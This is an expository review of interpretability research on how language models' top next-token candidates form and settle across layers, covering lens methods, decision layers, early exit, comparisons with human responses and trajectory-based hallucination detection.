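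Among the ten largest terms in each GPT-2 update, the strongest gave the token that took the lead an average score of 8.5, which multiplies its unnormalised probability by about 4,900. For tokens that lost the lead, the strongest score averaged 4.0. The mean over all ten terms was 1.3 for tokens that took the lead and only 0.1 for those that lost it. The old leader's score mostly stays the same while the model promotes another token, so a fall in rank is weak evidence that the model has ruled a candidate out.

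In the last few layers, however, some terms sharply lower the leading candidate. Geva and colleagues traced them to a small group of vectors, many of which promote rare tokens. These vectors are most active when the next token is easy to predict, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and they seem to leave the order of the top candidates unchanged. In Balogh's example from GPT-2 Small, "Lincoln" becomes the leading candidate to follow "Abraham" at the first layer and stays in the lead, but the last layer's perceptron slightly reduces its probability. A late drop in the leading candidate's probability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is uncertain.

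The settling layer can normally be identified only after the last layer has run. Geva and colleagues tried to identify it during the computation. Their rule stopped the computation when the largest terms at a layer resembled those from earlier saturation events. In WikiLM, it skipped 20% of the layers, about three of sixteen, and returned the model's final token 94.1% of the time. The places on the candidate list tend to settle roughly in order of rank, starting with the first.

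### Frequent words first

Gupta and colleagues studied the leading token at each layer before it settles. They ran GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on passages of English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to read the top token at every layer. They sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the text, while tokens outside the top thousand make up 35–40%.

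In Pythia-6.9B, the leading candidate at the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens for more than 75% of passages. Those ten tokens account for only about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent led for about 10% of passages in the early layers, and this share roughly quadrupled by the last layer.

Almost 80% of the frequent tokens that led at layer 1 differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all of the rare ones. For early guesses as a whole, the paper gives a figure of "more than 80%" in the introduction but 60–80% in the detailed results. Even when the final prediction is a frequent token, it is often not the one that led at layer 1. If a frequent token leads at layer 1 in 75 of 100 passages and 80% of those tokens are replaced, only 15 of the 75 passages keep their first leader, yet about 33 of the 100 end on a frequent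 token.

Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine. In the first layers, attention has added little information from the context, and the state has not yet passed through the perceptrons in the middle layers, where earlier research located much of the model's factual knowledge. Without that information, the best guess is a word that is common in any text. Later layers replace it as information from the context accumulates.

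The early part of this account depends on the lens. With the logit lens, most early leaders are tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers. The rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a nearly random reading will usually select one of them.

They also checked whether the tuned lens errs in the other direction, by inflating the probabilities of common tokens. Its average probability for each token matched the final layer's, so it did not. They then retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B and cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common leading candidate in the early layers.

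These checks make it unlikely that the lens was simply trained on too many common words, but they don't establish that the model itself predicts "the". When a state contains little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final output does best by returning each token's average probability. The most frequent tokens then lead on most passages because their averages are the highest, even though each is only a few per cent. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the tuned lens's early advantage comes from a constant fits this explanation. The safer conclusion is that neither lens can extract much information about the next token from the early states.

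### Word type and position in an answer

Some final tokens become the leading candidate much earlier than others. Gupta and colleagues labelled each predicted token by part of speech, using 100,000 passages per category for each model. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the leading candidate at about layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the leading candidate was almost twice as likely to match the final token when that token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

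Frequency and part of speech are hard to separate because determiners and prepositions are also among the most common tokens. A lens that returned "the" at every early layer, regardless of input, would be right early on every passage that ends in "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time a token reaches the top, but this doesn't remove the effect, because a default token that happens to be right stays at the top.

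Content words also vary widely in how early they take the lead. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" leads from the first of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. In two other examples from Balogh, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the second-to-last layer, and "second", in a passage about the speed of light, takes the lead only at the last layer. All three words can be nouns, so predictability in context must matter as well as word type.

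For factual questions, the layer at which a token emerges also depends on its position in the answer. Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, a set of 9,218 facts, and kept the prompts that each model answered correctly. The table gives the approximate layers at which answer tokens emerged in Pythia-6.9B.

| Answer token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
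| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more computation because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow, and that the rest are easier once the first is in the text. The fall from 27 to 12 supports the idea that later tokens are easier. The gap between one-token and three-token answers is weaker evidence of anticipation, because the two groups contain different facts and the longer answers may concern less familiar things. That gap also disappeared when the models answered incorrectly.

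### Questions with fixed options

Candidates follow a different course on multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues tested exam questions with options A to D, as well as sentiment, inference and paraphrase tasks, with four worked examples in each prompt. The valid options rose to the top of the list in the first half of the layers, then competed for the top rank in the second half. On the exam questions in Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked option kept changing, though the middle layers somewhat favored A. On the sentiment task, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

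Gupta and colleagues tested this two-stage account with activation patching, which doesn't depend on any lens. They copied the state at the answer position of a sentiment question into the same layer of an exam question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched a layer after a transition in the middle of the network, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

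In three of the four models, that transition matched the layer where the tuned lens first showed the valid options filling the top of the list. In Llama3-8B the lens placed it too late, because "Neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top on the sentiment task, and a lower-case letter sometimes replaced one of the capitals on the exam questions. The patching result is good evidence that the set of possible answers is fixed by the later layers, but it doesn't show when the model selects one.

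### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that this selection happens at a particular layer. They gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question. At every layer they used the logit lens to rank the option letters against one another, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. They then averaged, over all questions in a dataset, the rank of the option that the model eventually chose. The hard decision layer is the one with the steepest improvement:

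hard decision layer = the ℓ that maximises (average rank at ℓ−1) − (average rank at ℓ)

The results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, are typical. Random ordering would give an average rank of 2.5 and an accuracy of 25%.

| Model | Decision layer | Average rank of eventual choice, one layer before | Average rank at the decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
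|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

In Qwen, the options are in close to random order one layer before the decision layer, and at the decision layer the eventual choice ranks first on almost every question. Unlike these ranks, the accuracies are ambiguous. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe them in one place as the accuracies at the two layers on either side of the jump, and in another as averages over all the layers before it and all the layers from it onward. Only the first description would make them evidence of a jump at a single layer.

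The ranks also show that the other models' answers are much less settled at the hard decision layer. Llama's average rank of 1.52 means that between 17% and 52% of questions do not yet have their eventual answer in first place, depending on how far down the list those answers are. Those questions get their final answer in later layers. For Granite, the share is at least about 25%.

Every set of averages has a steepest step, so the position of the hard decision layer is more informative than its presence in all four models. The position was the same on all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on thousands of questions raised accuracy in most cases and did not move the layer, except that Llama's layer for SuperGPQA moved back to 18. Offering three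 or five options instead of four did not change its position.

The form of the labels affected how sharp the jump was. With the options labelled A to D, Qwen's accuracy on QASC, a dataset that requires combining facts, went from 31% to 70% at the decision layer and ended at 72%. With Roman numerals, it went from 27% to 57% at the same layer and ended at 77%, so 20 points of accuracy came after the supposed decision. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Roman numerals may be rarer as option labels in the training data.

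They also propose removing the layers after the decision to save computation, up to 44% of the network in Llama. This would reduce accuracy only slightly in Qwen with letter labels, but in Llama it would reduce accuracy by 14 to 17 points on three of the four datasets, by their own figures.

The claim of "committed inference" is therefore based on a sharp change in logit-lens rankings that was strongest in one model and one answer format. The researchers did not intervene on the model. When they followed Qwen's output tokens in free-form solutions to maths problems, the top token settled around layer 25, but the pattern was less pronounced and the other candidates showed no clear order.

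### Abrupt and gradual accounts

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) describes a slower process. The model had to answer a question from several documents, only one of which contained the answer. Kongmanee used the logit lens to find the layer where the correct token first took the lead and the layer from which it kept the lead, then measured the gap between them.

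Over ten runs, the correct token first took the lead at similar depths whether the relevant document was at the beginning, middle or end of the input, but it took many more layers to settle there when the document was in the middle. Accuracy was also lowest for those inputs. A gap between first leading and settling means that the correct token lost the lead to another token and then regained it, so the leading candidate changes earlier in the layers too, even if the final switch is abrupt.

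The accounts conflict less than they seem to because they rely on different measurements. Kongmanee follows a word that competes with the whole vocabulary, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank four letters against one another. Their prompts also share a format, which may be why so many questions settle at the same layer in Qwen. Tokens in ordinary text don't settle at a common layer. In Balogh's tuned-lens data for GPT-2 Small, the correct token first took the lead by the first layer for about 10% of tokens, at one of the next four layers for about 5%, and at one of the last seven for about 32%. No single layer accounted for more than about 6%. A curve averaged over such tokens rises gradually even if each token takes the lead in one step.

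A smooth change in the residual stream can also produce a sudden change of leader. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the states of adjacent layers in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and found an average cosine similarity of 0.930. This suggests that most layers make moderate corrections, though part of the similarity may come from a component that all the states share. If Sydney has a logit of 5.0 and Canberra 4.9, a correction that adds 0.2 to Canberra's logit makes Canberra the leader.

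### Late switches that repair or spoil a prediction

LLaDA is a masked diffusion model. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, using the context on both sides. Each pass runs through a stack of layers, so a lens can decode the candidates at every layer as in an ordinary language model. Zhong and colleagues did this for ten school-level maths problems and counted two kinds of change between adjacent layers:

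fix rate = share of positions where layer ℓ is wrong and layer ℓ+1 is right

break rate = share of positions where layer ℓ is right and layer ℓ+1 is wrong

The change in accuracy from one layer to the next equals the share of positions the later layer fixes minus the share it breaks. An accuracy curve therefore does not show how much switching takes place. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the later layer may have fixed 10% of positions and broken none, or fixed 30% and broken 20%.

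In LLaDA's later layers, the fix rate rose more than the break rate, so the net effect was positive. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly fix predictions and preserve those that already match. Their paper shows the rates only as curves, and they come from only ten problems.

These definitions also count a token as "right" if it matches the model's own final text. The model solved only seven of the ten problems, so in the other three, a late switch from a correct number to the wrong one in the final solution would count as a fix. The rates therefore show that late layers bring the candidates into line with the output, but not that they correct errors.

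Studies that compare the candidates with true answers show that late layers can replace a correct candidate with a wrong one. In Balogh's GPT-2 Small data, the correct candidate lost its lead for about one token in twelve. On SuperGPQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% after the decision layer to 32% at the output, so some questions must have gone from right to wrong. The test used 100 questions, so some of the drop could be chance, and after fine-tuning, accuracy rose over the same layers.

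### What else moves the settling layer

The evidence so far gives several reasons for late settling besides difficulty or doubt, which are often assumed to be the cause. These other reasons can distort a comparison between right and wrong answers. Suppose that function words settle at layer 5 and content words at layer 20, whether or not they are correct. If half of a model's correct tokens are function words but only a fifth of its wrong ones are, the correct tokens settle at layer 12.5 on average and the wrong ones at layer 17. The shares are invented, but the two layers are close to the ones Gupta and colleagues measured. A detector that used settling depth to find wrong tokens would seem to work here, but it would only be distinguishing function words from content words.

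The same problem arises if wrong answers are longer, contain rarer words or depend on documents in the middle of the input. Comparing questions with the same format and answers of the same type and length would remove much of it. A threshold from one model also may not suit another, since Hu found late settling in most of six open models but not all.

Even with matched questions, a change in the leading candidate could reflect different processes inside the model. Kongmanee notes that a poor logit-lens reading does not show that the answer is missing from a layer. Qwen might select an option at layer 25, or it might select one several layers earlier, store it in a direction that the unembedding matrix cannot decode, and convert it into a decodable form at layer 25. Both processes would produce the same candidate trajectory, so distinguishing them would require an intervention such as activation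 patching.

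## Tests of what stability among the candidates means

A leading candidate that stops changing doesn't by itself show that the model has finished with that token, because the remaining layers may do work that the lens doesn't show. Researchers have checked whether those layers still matter by following the lower-ranked candidates, skipping the later layers, and comparing the trajectories with records of people answering the same questions.

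### The second and third candidates settle later

In a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Lioubashevski and colleagues asked what a model does after its top token settles. In the 2024 preprint, they ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles and read every layer with the logit lens. They kept only the tokens whose top candidate had settled by layer 40 of 48, an 85% cutoff. For each of these tokens, they found the layer at which each of the first five places on the candidate list settled, then ranked those layers from earliest to latest.

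On average, first place settled earliest, second place next, and so on down to fifth. Every step was statistically significant, but averages over so many tokens can hide a lot of disorder. The strict version of Kendall's tau shows how much. It compares every pair of places on a token's list, counting C pairs in which the higher place settled first and D pairs in which it settled later or at the same layer:

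τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The average was 0.187, so the higher place settled strictly first in about 59% of pairs. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the settling layers gave an average this high, so the order is real. But it is too weak to predict confidently which of two candidates will settle first for a particular token.

The same tendency appeared in the image classifier ViT-L/16 (τ = 0.149) and in the text decoder of the speech recogniser Whisper-large (τ = 0.210). In Whisper, the averages were in order only for the first three places.

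Lioubashevski and colleagues explain the order in which the tokens settle as a series of tasks. The first task is to determine the top token, the second is to determine the second-ranked token, and the model switches to the next task at the layer where each token settles. On this reading, a stable top token means that the model has moved from the first task to the second.

### Reading the task from the hidden state

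If the model works through numbered tasks, its hidden state might contain the task number. To test this, Lioubashevski and colleagues labelled states up to and including the first settling layer as task 1, those after it up to the second settling layer as task 2, and so on. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the state. Each layer contributed equally to every class, so the classifier couldn't succeed based on a state's depth in the network alone.

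The classifier was right 91.4% of the time, while guessing among the five tasks would give 20%. In a control experiment that trained it on random vectors with the same mean and variance as the real states, accuracy fell to 20.6%. It was less accurate on the image model (63.8%, with guessing at 20%) and the speech model (52.7%, with guessing at 25%).

The control shows that the classifier needs real states, but it doesn't show which feature the classifier uses. Any linear feature that grows as the prediction sharpens would help the classifier, whether or not the model uses that feature to keep track of a task. The paper also doesn't say whether the split between training and test sets kept all the layers of a token together. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so a random split would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set and inflate the accuracy.

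### Moving a settled state to another position

An intervention could show whether the settled state affects what follows. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked for pairs of positions in the same text, at most 40 tokens apart, where the model ended on the same top token but settled at least ten layers apart. In one example, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and layer 40 after "the". They took the output of layer 25 at "wanted" and fed it into layer 26 at "the". "Artist" then led from layer 26 onward, 14 layers earlier than before.

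Lioubashevski and colleagues did this for 200 pairs, taking states from up to five layers before the settling layer and up to five after it. States from the settling layer or later usually made the top token settle at the receiving layer, while states from earlier layers almost never did. They compare this to a switch that turns on at the settling layer and stays on.

However, the experiment moves the whole state, and a state from the settling layer already has the final token in first place. The receiving position was also going to end on that token, so its later layers were unlikely to displace it. A state from several layers earlier would still need the updates from the layers in between before the token could take a lasting lead. The experiment would therefore probably show a similar jump even if the state contained no switch. A more selective test would change the state only along the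 direction the classifier uses and check whether the model starts to settle its second candidate.

### An untrained network also settles in order

Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the observations and the classifier test on a GPT-2 XL with random weights. Its predictions were arbitrary, yet its top four candidates also tended to settle in order of rank.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
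| Average strict τ | 0.187 | 0.082 |
| Pairs in strict order (calculated from τ) | 59% | 54% |
| Tokens with a positive τ | 67% | 49% |
| Tasks the classifier had to tell apart | 5 | 3 |
| Classifier accuracy | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy on random vectors | 20.6% | 32.7% |

The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because a random guess is right more often with three tasks than with five. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the trained network scores 0.89 and the untrained one 0.79.

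Lioubashevski and colleagues take this result to show that ordered settling is intrinsic to the transformer architecture. They see it as support for their account, which they contrast with the view that each layer gradually refines the prediction. But a random network has not learned a procedure for choosing a second-best token. If tokens still settle in order in such a network, and the task number can still be read from it, neither finding is good evidence that a trained network works through a series of tasks.

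Gradual change could also make first place settle before second, and second before third, if the gaps between the final logits get smaller down the list. Suppose four tokens end with logits of 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.2, and each logit moves closer to its final value with each layer. First place is certain once every logit is within 0.5 of its final value, because the top two final logits are 1 apart. Second place is certain only when every logit is within 0.25, and third place when every logit is within 0.15.

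Gaps near the top of a long list usually shrink like this. If the logits follow a bell curve, as they roughly do in a network with random weights, the average gap between places k and k + 1 is close to proportional to 1/k for the first few places. This explanation also doesn't require the layers to do anything purposeful, since fewer updates separate a later layer from the final state. The paper doesn't test the explanation. One test would be to compare tokens with equal gaps between their top candidates and see whether the order remains.

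Untrained networks also have more structure than one might expect. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained models. In a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, the token most often ranked first took that place 58.5 times as often as it would have by chance. The states for different inputs became more alike with depth, and their average cosine similarity reached 0.46 at the final layer.

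Li and colleagues traced this mainly to the multilayer perceptrons. The perceptrons' activation function treats positive and negative values differently, which gives their outputs a shared component regardless of the input. Attention then averages over positions, which preserves the shared component and cancels some of the rest. The average cosine was 0.25 without attention and close to zero without the perceptrons.

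As the states converge on a shared direction, the ranking of tokens along that direction could become more stable. This link is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not measure settling order. The bias was much weaker in their small Llama-style model, where the favourite token came first in less than 0.1% of sequences, compared with between 2.6% and 10.2% in the GPT-2-style models. An untrained Llama might therefore settle in a less orderly way than the untrained GPT-2 XL.

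Training does seem to add something, since the order is stronger in the trained network. The trained network's lower-ranked candidates also seem to carry useful information. When GPT-2 XL's top candidate was wrong, the second was right 32.0% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17.1% if the last layer had determined it. Some of this difference may arise because the second candidate is both more likely to be right and quicker to settle in easier contexts.

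Lower-ranked candidates that keep changing after the top token has settled are a poor sign of uncertainty, because they do this on average in every model that Lioubashevski and colleagues tested, including the untrained one.

### Stopping when the model looks stable

If stable candidates meant a prediction was finished, a model could stop at the layer where they became stable and return the same token with less computation. This is called early exit, and the stopping rule that Geva and colleagues tried on WikiLM was a simple form of it. In 2022, Schuster and colleagues introduced a more general system, Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM), which chooses an exit layer for each token so that easy tokens use fewer layers than hard ones. One of its rules stops when the top candidate's probability is far enough above the second candidate's. Another stops when the hidden states of two consecutive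 layers are similar enough.

Lioubashevski and colleagues tested both rules on GPT-2 XL. The table shows the results for the similarity rule, with the share of layers skipped calculated from the reported speedups.

| Cosine required between consecutive states | Layers skipped | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | 33% | 25.6% |
| 0.988 | 22% | 30.6% |
| 0.990 | 11% | 35.3% |
| 0.992 | 4% | 37.2% |
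| 0.995 | 0.3% | 37.5% |

High similarity between the states of neighbouring layers is weak evidence that the prediction has stopped changing. The model lost almost a third of its correct predictions when it stopped at a cosine of 0.986. That cosine corresponds to an angle of only about 10 degrees, but a dozen layers that each turn the state by 10 degrees can change it greatly.

Lioubashevski and colleagues' rule stops at the first layer that their classifier assigns to task 2. It skipped about 16% of the layers and was 40.0% accurate. The probability rule's best accuracy was 35.9%, when it skipped about 11% of the layers.

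The classifier rule also beat the 37.5% in the last row of the table, which is odd because the model skipped almost nothing there and should have performed about as well as the full network. Stopping early may sometimes have kept a correct token that later layers would have replaced, but the paper doesn't examine this.

These tests also leave out one problem with stopping early. Later positions use the states of earlier positions at every layer, so a system that actually stops must fill in the states it never computed. CALM copies the exit state into the skipped layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues instead let the model compute every layer and only checked which token it would have returned, citing CALM's finding that copying has a negligible effect. In general, though, the layers after the settling layer may still be computing information that later tokens need, and a stable next-token candidate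 doesn't show whether they are.

### Early exit in newer models

Wei and colleagues tested whether recent models still have more layers than they need. They compared each layer with the final layer in eight models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Mamba families, using 100 prompts from each of four datasets on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They measured the overlap between the layers' top-10 lists and the cosine similarity between their hidden states and between their full sets of logits.

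In most of the models, all three were low in the early layers and rose gradually toward the end. In Llama2-7B, released in 2023, the rise began earlier and was smoother. In newer models such as Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, similarity stayed fairly low for most of the network and climbed sharply near the output. The hidden-state curves varied little between inputs, so they reflect the model more than the difficulty of a particular token.

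Wei and colleagues then simulated early exit using the final layer's logits, which no real early-exit system has when it decides whether to stop. They ran every layer, compared each layer's logits with the final ones, and took the top token from the first layer whose similarity passed a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than five percentage points. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

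| Model | MMLU: layers skipped | MMLU: accuracy, full and early | GSM8K: layers skipped | GSM8K: accuracy, full and early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 41%, 38% | 2.13% | 21%, 17% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 54%, 52% | 0.04% | 37%, 33% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 76%, 73% | 0.18% | 85%, 82% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 24%, 24% | 0% | 53%, 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 41%, 39% | 0.62% | 54%, 51% |
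| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 74%, 69% | 4.48% | 61%, 57% |

Skipping layers reduced computation very little. On MMLU, Llama3-8B skipped the equivalent of one layer for every 17 tokens, and its accuracy still fell by two points. Llama2-7B skipped more, but its number of correct answers on GSM8K fell by about a fifth.

Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, but the bound applies only to exit rules based on logit similarity, which can be high even when the top tokens differ. A rule that stopped exactly at the settling layer would never change the output under greedy decoding. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network* gives a median settling depth of 0.87 for gpt-oss-20B. If that depth also held for these prompts, such a rule would let half of the tokens skip at least an eighth of the network, an average saving of at least 6% with no loss of accuracy. It is hard for a real system to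 tell, before the last layer, whether the candidate has settled.

The choice of similarity measure also mattered. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, stopping by top-10 overlap or hidden-state similarity preserved accuracy at every threshold but saved hardly any layers. Stopping by logit similarity saved many layers at low thresholds but sharply reduced accuracy. In this model, agreement with the final candidate list was therefore a safe signal for stopping, but it came too late to skip many layers.

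To compare models without running each one on a task, Wei and colleagues define an early-exit score. For layer ℓ of L, the skip ratio is w_ℓ = (L − ℓ)/L, and S_ℓ is the similarity to the last layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = average over ℓ of S_ℓ^α · w_ℓ^(1−α)

The exponent α sets how much similarity counts relative to layers saved. Wei and colleagues report that scores have fallen as models have developed. Llama scores fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.44 for Llama3.3-8B, then rose slightly to 0.47 for Llama4-Scout. But Qwen scores rose from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B, and the highest score, 0.59, was for gpt-oss-20B, a 2025 model.

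The scores also have a narrow range. If α is 0.5 and a cosine of −1 becomes 0, a model whose logits at every earlier layer were uncorrelated with the final ones would score about 0.47, and one whose logits matched the final ones from the first layer on would score only 0.67. Small differences between models therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

The effect of training is clearer. In early checkpoints of Pythia-12B, logit similarity to the last layer rose roughly linearly with depth. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose late. Instruction tuning delayed the rise further in Qwen3-4B. Training can also have the opposite effect. A version of Llama3-8B that its developers trained for early exit scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original. The depth at which a model becomes stable therefore depends partly on what its developers trained it to do and partly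 on how hard the token is.

### Competition between an intuitive and a correct answer

Late settling might still track difficulty when one model answers questions of the same kind. People take longer and make more mistakes on harder questions, so their responses provide an outside measure of difficulty. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared people's responses with trajectories from two image models and 18 language models, which ranged from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Most of the tasks included questions with a tempting wrong answer.

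| Domain | Example of a tempting answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Chicago for Illinois, instead of Springfield | 56 people typed answers |
| Choosing between two cities | The same | 41 people pressed a key |
| Classifying animals | A whale as a fish | 108 people, with mouse movements recorded |
| Gender cues | "Man" for a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother | None |
| Judging arguments | "Valid" for an invalid argument with a believable conclusion | Accuracy and response times |
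| Recognising distorted images | None | Accuracy and response times |

For each question with two competing answers, Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the two at every layer:

Δ_ℓ = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(intuitive)

A negative value means that the layer favours the intuitive answer. For answers of several tokens, they used only the first token. From these values they calculated two measures. The time to decision is the first layer from which Δ stays at or above zero, or the last layer if the model never comes to prefer the correct answer. (The paper's formula has a maximum where its description calls for a minimum.) The change-of-mind measure captures how strongly the model favoured the intuitive answer before moving away from it. If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer:

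change of mind = min(0, Δ_L) − m if m is negative, and 0 otherwise

Three invented five-layer models show how the measures behave.

| | Δ at layers 1 to 5 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers Chicago | −1, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Switches to Springfield | −1, −2, −1, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Always prefers Springfield | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 1 |

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. When recalling capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the intuitive but wrong city in its middle layers and the correct one later. GPT-2 favoured the intuitive city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B always favoured the correct one.

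Hu and colleagues interpret the early preference as interference from a competing answer. Word frequency could also explain part of it. The tempting city was always the most populous in its state or country, so its name is probably more common in text than the capital's. "Fish" is also a more common word than "mammal". An early layer that defaults to common words, as in the guess-then-refine account, would favour the larger city and "fish" even without competition between answers.

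The two exceptions fit this explanation. In the gender and argument tasks, the change-of-mind measure was not higher for questions with a competitor. Each task draws its answers from the same pair of words whether or not the question has a competitor, so frequency gives the tempting answer no general advantage. However, the time to decision was still generally longer for questions with a competitor, and frequency doesn't explain that.

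The measures also compare only two tokens. A layer can rank Chicago above Springfield while ranking both far below hundreds of other tokens. This is most likely in the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. Hu and colleagues checked their results with the tuned lens, on the models that had one, and found similar correlations with the human data.

### What the layers add to predictions of human behaviour

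A model's final output already predicts a good deal about which questions people find hard. To test whether the earlier layers add anything, Hu and colleagues first predicted each human measure from four properties of the final layer: the entropy, the correct answer's rank, its log probability and its advantage over the intuitive answer. They then added one measure of the trajectory at a time, such as the time to decision, the total entropy across layers or the layer where the correct answer's probability rose fastest.

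They judged each addition by its Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the human data is with the extra measure to how probable it is without it. A factor of 3 means the data is three times as probable with the measure. Many additions improved the predictions, including some that used the change-of-mind measure or the time to decision. The results were similar when the starting point was a layer halfway through the network instead of the last one.

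The size of the improvement is hard to judge. The paper shows the Bayes factors only in graphs, and a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. With enough trials, a very small improvement can have a large Bayes factor. In many of the about 4,000 combinations of language model, trajectory measure and human measure, the trajectory measure explained almost none of the variation in human behaviour. The results support the claim that trajectories contain some information about human difficulty that the final layer lacks, but they don't identify one measure that works in every case.

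They also don't show that people and models process a question in the same way. Hu and colleagues conclude only that similar properties of a question may make it easier or harder for both. An obscure capital, for example, could take longer to settle in a model and longer for a person to recall, even if the two processes have nothing else in common.

Larger models predicted human behaviour better for judging arguments and choosing between two cities, but worse for classifying animals, and for recalling capitals the benefit of size levelled off. Hu and colleagues leave the reasons to future work, but their results for individual models suggest one. If a model prefers the correct answer from the first layer on every question, its time to decision is always 1 and its change of mind is always 0, so these measures can't distinguish the questions that people answer at once from those that make them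 hesitate. A model that is too weak for the task has a similar problem, because it may favour the wrong answer at every layer. The best match to human behaviour would then come from a model for which some questions are hard but not all, and the size of that model would depend on the task.

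## Direct comparisons of correct and incorrect answers

To test whether a model's candidate tokens change differently before a mistake, researchers compare their trajectories across layers for correct and wrong answers. The results conflict. When Llama2-7B-chat answered factual questions in its own words, the trajectories for wrong answers differed clearly from those for correct ones. When five models answered multiple-choice questions, the trajectories for correct and wrong answers rose at the same layers, and wrong answers settled only slightly later. The form of the answer and the type of word that begins a wrong answer probably each explain part of the conflict.

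### One fact, several wordings

Correct and wrong answers usually come from different questions, so any difference between their trajectories may be due to the questions. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, reduced this problem by comparing answers about the same fact. They took facts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple relations such as a country's capital or a person's profession, and wrote several prompts for each relation, more than 30,000 in all. They then looked for facts that Llama2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. They call these cases hallucinations about known facts, because the model had produced the correct answer at least once.

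One pair of prompts concerns Isaac Barrow, a mathematician. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

For each pair, Jiang and colleagues followed three tokens through the model's 32 layers. The table shows how often each token ranked first or in the top five under the logit lens. Each figure is the token's highest rate at any layer before the output, averaged over relations.

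| Token | Prompt | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the correct output | Answered correctly | 78% | 93% |
| First token of the correct answer | Answered wrongly | 31% | 57% |
| First token of the wrong output | Answered wrongly | 68% | 93% |

They also plotted the tokens' average probabilities. Under the tuned lens, the probability of a correct output started near zero and rose steeply at around layer 20. A wrong output was visible well before layer 20, in Barrow's case from the first layer, and its probability showed no comparable jump. Under the logit lens the order was reversed, and wrong outputs appeared after correct ones, only in the last two layers.

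Jiang and colleagues conclude that successful recall has an extraction point at around layer 20, where the model retrieves the fact and starts converting it into output. In their account, when the model answers incorrectly, it skips this step and carries an early guess through to the final layer.

To test whether the curves could be used to detect errors, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the output token's probability at every layer. The classifier needed only the token the model had produced, not the right answer. With the curves from both lenses, it was right 88% of the time for Llama2-7B-chat and its 13B version, 87% for OPT-6.7B and 82% for Pythia-6.9B.

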